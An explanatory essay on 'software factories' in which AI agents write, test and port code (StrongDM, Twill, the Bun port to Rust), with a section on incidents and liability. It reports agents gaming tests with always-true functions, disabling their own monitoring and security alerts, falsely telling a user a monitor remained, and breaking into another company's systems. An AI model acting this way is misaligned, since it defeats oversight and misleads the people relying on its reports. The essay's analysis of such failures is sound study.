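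Justin McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two engineers in July 2025. They call their method a software factory. People specify what the software should do, and agents write the code, run it and revise it until it passes the checks. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on the models still has room to improve.

### Why StrongDM moved its checks out of the code

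The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true". If a function has to decide whether an employee may open a database, and the only test uses an employee with permission, this shortcut passes the test but gives every employee access.

Adding broader tests did not solve the problem, because an agent can rewrite any test stored with the code, or write code that does just enough to pass it. So the team turned to scenarios, which describe from start to finish how somebody uses the software. For instance, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get it, and lose it after changing departments. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code cannot see them, like the hidden tests in a benchmark.

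A language model judges whether each run through a scenario went well. StrongDM's software itself contains agents, so two runs of the same scenario can differ and both be acceptable. The team therefore replaced the usual pass or fail with a share, which it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = (runs that probably satisfy the user) / (all observed runs).

If the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and the model approves 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. This average can hide a serious fault, because all 30 failures might come from the one scenario in which a dismissed employee has to lose access. That scenario would then fail 60% of the time. The model's mistakes can also inflate the score. If 90% of runs are good, and the model approves all of those and half of the bad ones, measured satisfaction is 95%. McCarthy does not give the team's scores or the score it requires before a release.

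### Testing against copies of other companies' services

StrongDM's software manages permissions in services such as Slack, a workplace chat application, and Okta, which handles logins. Running thousands of tests on the real services would exceed their usage limits and might look like an attack, so the team had agents build working copies of six services: Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies, repeat a test under identical conditions, and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

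Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, visited the team in October 2025. As he understood it, the team made the copies by giving an agent a service's public documentation and having it write an imitation (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison, 2026). Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later added that the agents aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that other programs use to communicate with the service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, each copy is then compared with the live service until the team finds no more differences.

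That comparison partly answers an objection in *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's announcement. One commenter argued that a faulty copy makes the test results wrong too, and another asked what happens when a service changes. A copy that matched Slack in October can be wrong by December, so the team would have to keep repeating the comparison. A weather prototype tested on a copied forecast service would have the same problem if the real service changed its format.

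### Agents that judge agents

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the method. Its main technical objection is that the same kind of system writes the code and checks whether it works, so the checker may miss the same faults as the writer. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent aiming for a high satisfaction score may find ways to raise it that do not help the user.

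In experiments, programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, which supports the first objection. Hidden scenarios make the shortcuts harder to take, but they don't make the judge interpret users' needs differently from the writer. StrongDM publishes a list of the models it runs and the role of each, so the writer and the judge may be different models. Using different models would probably reduce the errors they share but not eliminate them.

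The Stanford post overstates when it claims that no person wrote the test that validated a given result, since by its own description people at StrongDM design the specifications and curate the scenarios. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that the scenarios are really the code, because people maintain them in the same way. On this view, StrongDM still has human review, but people review the scenarios instead of the program's source code. It then matters whether the scenarios cover enough. Another commenter doubted that they would include attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form, unless an engineer who understood the code thought of it.

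Willison was more favourable. He compared the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective, though he said security software was the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. The price, about $20,000 a month per engineer, put him off. His account is good evidence that the system existed and ran, because he saw working demonstrations three months after the team began, but demonstrations cannot show how many faults reached customers.

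StrongDM has published little else that outsiders could use to judge its results. Neither McCarthy's announcement nor the company's own post, in which StrongDM describes the factory as what happens "when validation replaces code review", includes defect rates. The team did publish cxdb, a storage system with about 32,000 lines of code, but a commenter found that all its recorded changes had been merged into one, so the methods of the repository studies can't be applied to it. McCarthy has since left to found Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his profile on Sched, a site for conference programmes, but the profile doesn't include any results.

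### A small team that counts its urgent repairs

*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports that a team of two at Twill, a hiring marketplace, went from merging 31 changes a month in April to 931 in November. The November rate is about 31 changes a day, which two people can hardly read closely. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) explains that the factory replaced a system built without programming that the company had outgrown.

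Urgent repairs to the live system did not grow in proportion. The team made eight in August, when the new platform opened to users, and seven of them fixed defects. It made four in October, two of which fixed defects, and four in November, one of which did. One defect in November's 931 changes is about 0.1%, but this figure leaves out every fault that could wait for the next ordinary release. A team that merges 31 changes a day could fix many of those without anyone counting them.

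The checks behind these numbers are far more extensive than those in SelfEvolve or the weather prototype, and Twill pays more for running them than for the AI itself. Some of them address weaknesses that experiments have found in model-written tests:

- **Proof that a test works.** An agent has to undo its own fix, show that a named test then fails, and restore the fix.
- **Real components.** Most tests of the server use a real database instead of a stand-in, with about 900 test files.
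- **A fixed time zone.** One set of tests runs in a chosen time zone because date bugs can hide in the time zone of the test machine. Such a run could expose the Beijing clock, provided that the test expected the right date.
- **Rules from past mistakes.** Dozens of checks began as a bug or a near miss, and most of these first have to show that they can fail.

People also check the work at several points. An owner approves database changes, someone looks at every visual difference before a release, and someone signs in and clicks through the product afterward. So the Twill figures describe code that agents wrote, automatic tests checked heavily, and people approved at the riskiest points. They are weak evidence about a system in which an end user is the only person involved.

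### The port of Bun to another language

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun from Zig to Rust had a stronger check than either factory. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to release memory after use. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used, so he has an interest in the result.

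In each loop, one agent wrote a piece of Rust, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers noticed that it released a block of memory immediately after handing it to a library that would release it later.

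Sumner also read many of the agents' outputs and compared much of the Rust with the original. But the merged change added just over a million lines, and reading them nonstop at one line a second would have taken longer than the port did.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Because the tests were written in TypeScript, they could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.39 million comparisons in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he made sure that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. When the agents began to write long comments defending their workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject such code instead of correcting individual lines himself.

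The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from expressions that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. Zig's "assert" check always runs the operation inside it, but the Rust counterpart that the agents chose omits the operation from the version that users receive. One such operation added a file to the list of files that Bun reloads during development, so reloading broke for some users but worked in the developers' own build.

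In another regression, an agent left a temporary number in place, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects have more file names than that. A test suite with over a million comparisons can miss this kind of fault if none of its projects exceeds the new limit.

Anthropic put the new version into its coding agent, Claude Code, on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own installation, which supports the claim that the port was in use. By July, Sumner's team had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixed. The translation does not account for all of these fixes, because the team kept working on the code after merging it.

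### Why a copy is easier to check than something new

Let P be the old program and Q the new one. For most inputs x, a faithful port has to satisfy

Q(x) = P(x).

The old program, P, gives the expected result for any input, so no agent has to work out the answers, and the number of tests is limited only by what the computer can run. Millions of people had also used P and had already found many of its mistakes. A new function has no earlier program to check its results against.

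StrongDM's work shows this difference too. Its copy of Slack has a strong oracle, because the team can send the same message to the real Slack and compare the results. For its own product, the team has only the scenarios and the judge. It tries to get some of the same advantage by giving agents a working example of something similar to what they are building, a technique that StrongDM's *Techniques* calls gene transfusion. The example helps with the parts that the two programs share.

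But an exact copy keeps the original's mistakes. The agents working on Bun copied an error that went one position past the end of a list, and the lower limit on file names made that error possible to reach. Similarly, if someone ported weather_forecast.py to Rust exactly, comparing the two versions would not reveal the Beijing clock mistake, because both would contain it.

The original may also change while agents copy it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, pointed this out in November after agents had ported its 185,000 lines of C to Rust. Willison quotes him as saying that the curl project merged slightly more than 200 bug fixes during the roughly three weeks of the port, and that none of the copies have them. A program without those fixes would still pass a check against an oracle from the first day of the port.

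A self-extending system could use this kind of check when it reorganises or speeds up a function that already works, but not when it adds new behaviour, which is most of what users ask for.

### Three incidents

The Bun port led to an incident, and OpenAI disclosed two others in October 2026 that involved agents doing internal coding tasks.

| Incident | Permission the agents held | Missing check | Harm | Remedy |
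|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, May 2026 | To edit one shared copy of the project and run version-control commands | Nothing protected one agent's unfinished work from another | Agents interfered with each other's work, and the port had to pause | A ban on the commands involved |
| OpenAI, 3 October 2026 | To repair a testing system | The agent could switch off alerts about its own work | Automatic alerts to the security team stopped | Work on making monitoring harder to disable |
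| OpenAI, found 6 October 2026 | To migrate a program, using another project as a model | The agent could remove the program's monitor | The program lost its monitor, and a programmer got a false denial | The same, plus new tests for a tendency to evade monitoring |

The agents on Bun began interfering with each other's work about two minutes after Sumner started them on all 1,448 files. One ran a command that puts unfinished changes aside, another restored them, and a third ran one that discards everything not yet saved to the project's history. Each command is harmless for a programmer working alone, but the agents were sharing files. Sumner could not give each agent its own copy of the project because the copies would not fit on the disk. He banned the commands instead, though only by instruction, and later used four copies with 16 agents each to speed up the work. When the agents ran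 Bun's more demanding tests, he decided that instructions did not isolate them enough and had the operating system limit their memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team during a repair because it had earlier received an order not to send messages while it searched a chat application's history. The order made sense for the search, but whoever gave it was probably not thinking of security alerts.

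In the other OpenAI case, the agent removed a monitor so that the program would match the one it was imitating. The user was then falsely told that the monitor was still there. In both cases, the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguard and then read a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

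Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not count the two cases among its most severe. In July, its agents had broken into another company's systems, which was far more serious but did not arise from a code change that OpenAI had asked for. The October cases are still troubling for unreviewed changes, because the lost safeguard was the one meant to reveal such behaviour. They resemble the laboratory cases in which an agent changed more than anyone had requested. The false denial also shows that an agent's summary of its own change is no substitute for comparing the files before and after.

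OpenAI says that it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, but that it may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly. Clearer instructions might help if that is the cause, but might not if the models tend to avoid being watched. Putting the monitor where the agent has no permission to edit it would help in either case, and seems the safer choice while the cause is unknown.

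### How common are such successes and failures?

Teams choose what to publish. Suppose 50 small teams stop reviewing code, and each has a one-in-five chance of getting through the year without a serious incident, purely by luck. About ten will succeed, and those ten have the most reason to publish. The other 40 may prefer to say nothing. Readers who see only the ten reports would conclude that skipping review is safe.

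News reports of incidents have the opposite problem, because they describe failures without giving the total number of coding tasks. Two disabled monitors would be alarming in a thousand tasks but much less so in ten million. Companies also know only about the cases they detect, and an agent that disables a monitor makes its own case harder to find.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra comes closer to a usable comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The comparison is informative because both models faced the same kind of work. However, the overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model, and the flags cover only behaviour that the monitoring detected. One of the two October incidents involved Astra.

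Even when a team has published a success, the cause is unclear. McCarthy credits better models. He writes that agents' errors piled up until the program collapsed before a new version of Claude 3.5 appeared in October 2024, and that afterwards they "began to compound correctness". Willison sees a further jump in reliability in November 2025. But the team also introduced tests, scenarios and copied services over the same period, and it never reports leaving one of them out to see what happened. Much newer models still had trouble in the long-run benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about how much of the success to credit to better models.

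### Who answers for code that nobody has read

The Stanford post asks whether the engineers who designed the factory, the provider of the model, or the company that sold the product is liable when unreviewed code fails. It argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties have never had to deal with software that no person reviewed. McCarthy's announcement does not address who is liable.

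Customers also have little information for judging the software. A vendor could truthfully tell them that agents wrote the product, other agents tested it on copies of their services, and the score was high enough. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, so a buyer cannot tell how much reassurance this offers. Contracts still disclaim liability in the same words as when engineers read the code. The Stanford post suggests a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or to the accuracy of the copied services, but says that no vendor has offered one. Insurers have no category for such software, and investors might see a warranty as an unnecessary risk.

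Agents already repair many of their own faults once someone has found them, so the prediction in the same post that nobody will know why such software fails or how to fix it seems too strong. Still, developers are coming to understand less of their own software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the program's developers say none of them has a complete picture of it. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team also admits that it still lacks one of the controls it wants.

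Osmani (2026), in *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, argues that a software factory still needs an owner. In all three incidents, the missing protection was something only the operator could have provided, which suggests that providing such protections is the owner's job. OpenAI similarly warns developers that its monitoring service can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

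In a self-extending expense tracker, the person who requests a function usually cannot judge its code or see what it has permission to access. The operator chooses the validator, sets the permissions and decides whether to keep a backup. It would therefore be unreasonable to hold the user responsible for a function that passed every check and then overwrote expenses.csv. If the user runs the system alone on a personal computer, they are also the operator, and the only other people who could have added the missing check are the system's developers.
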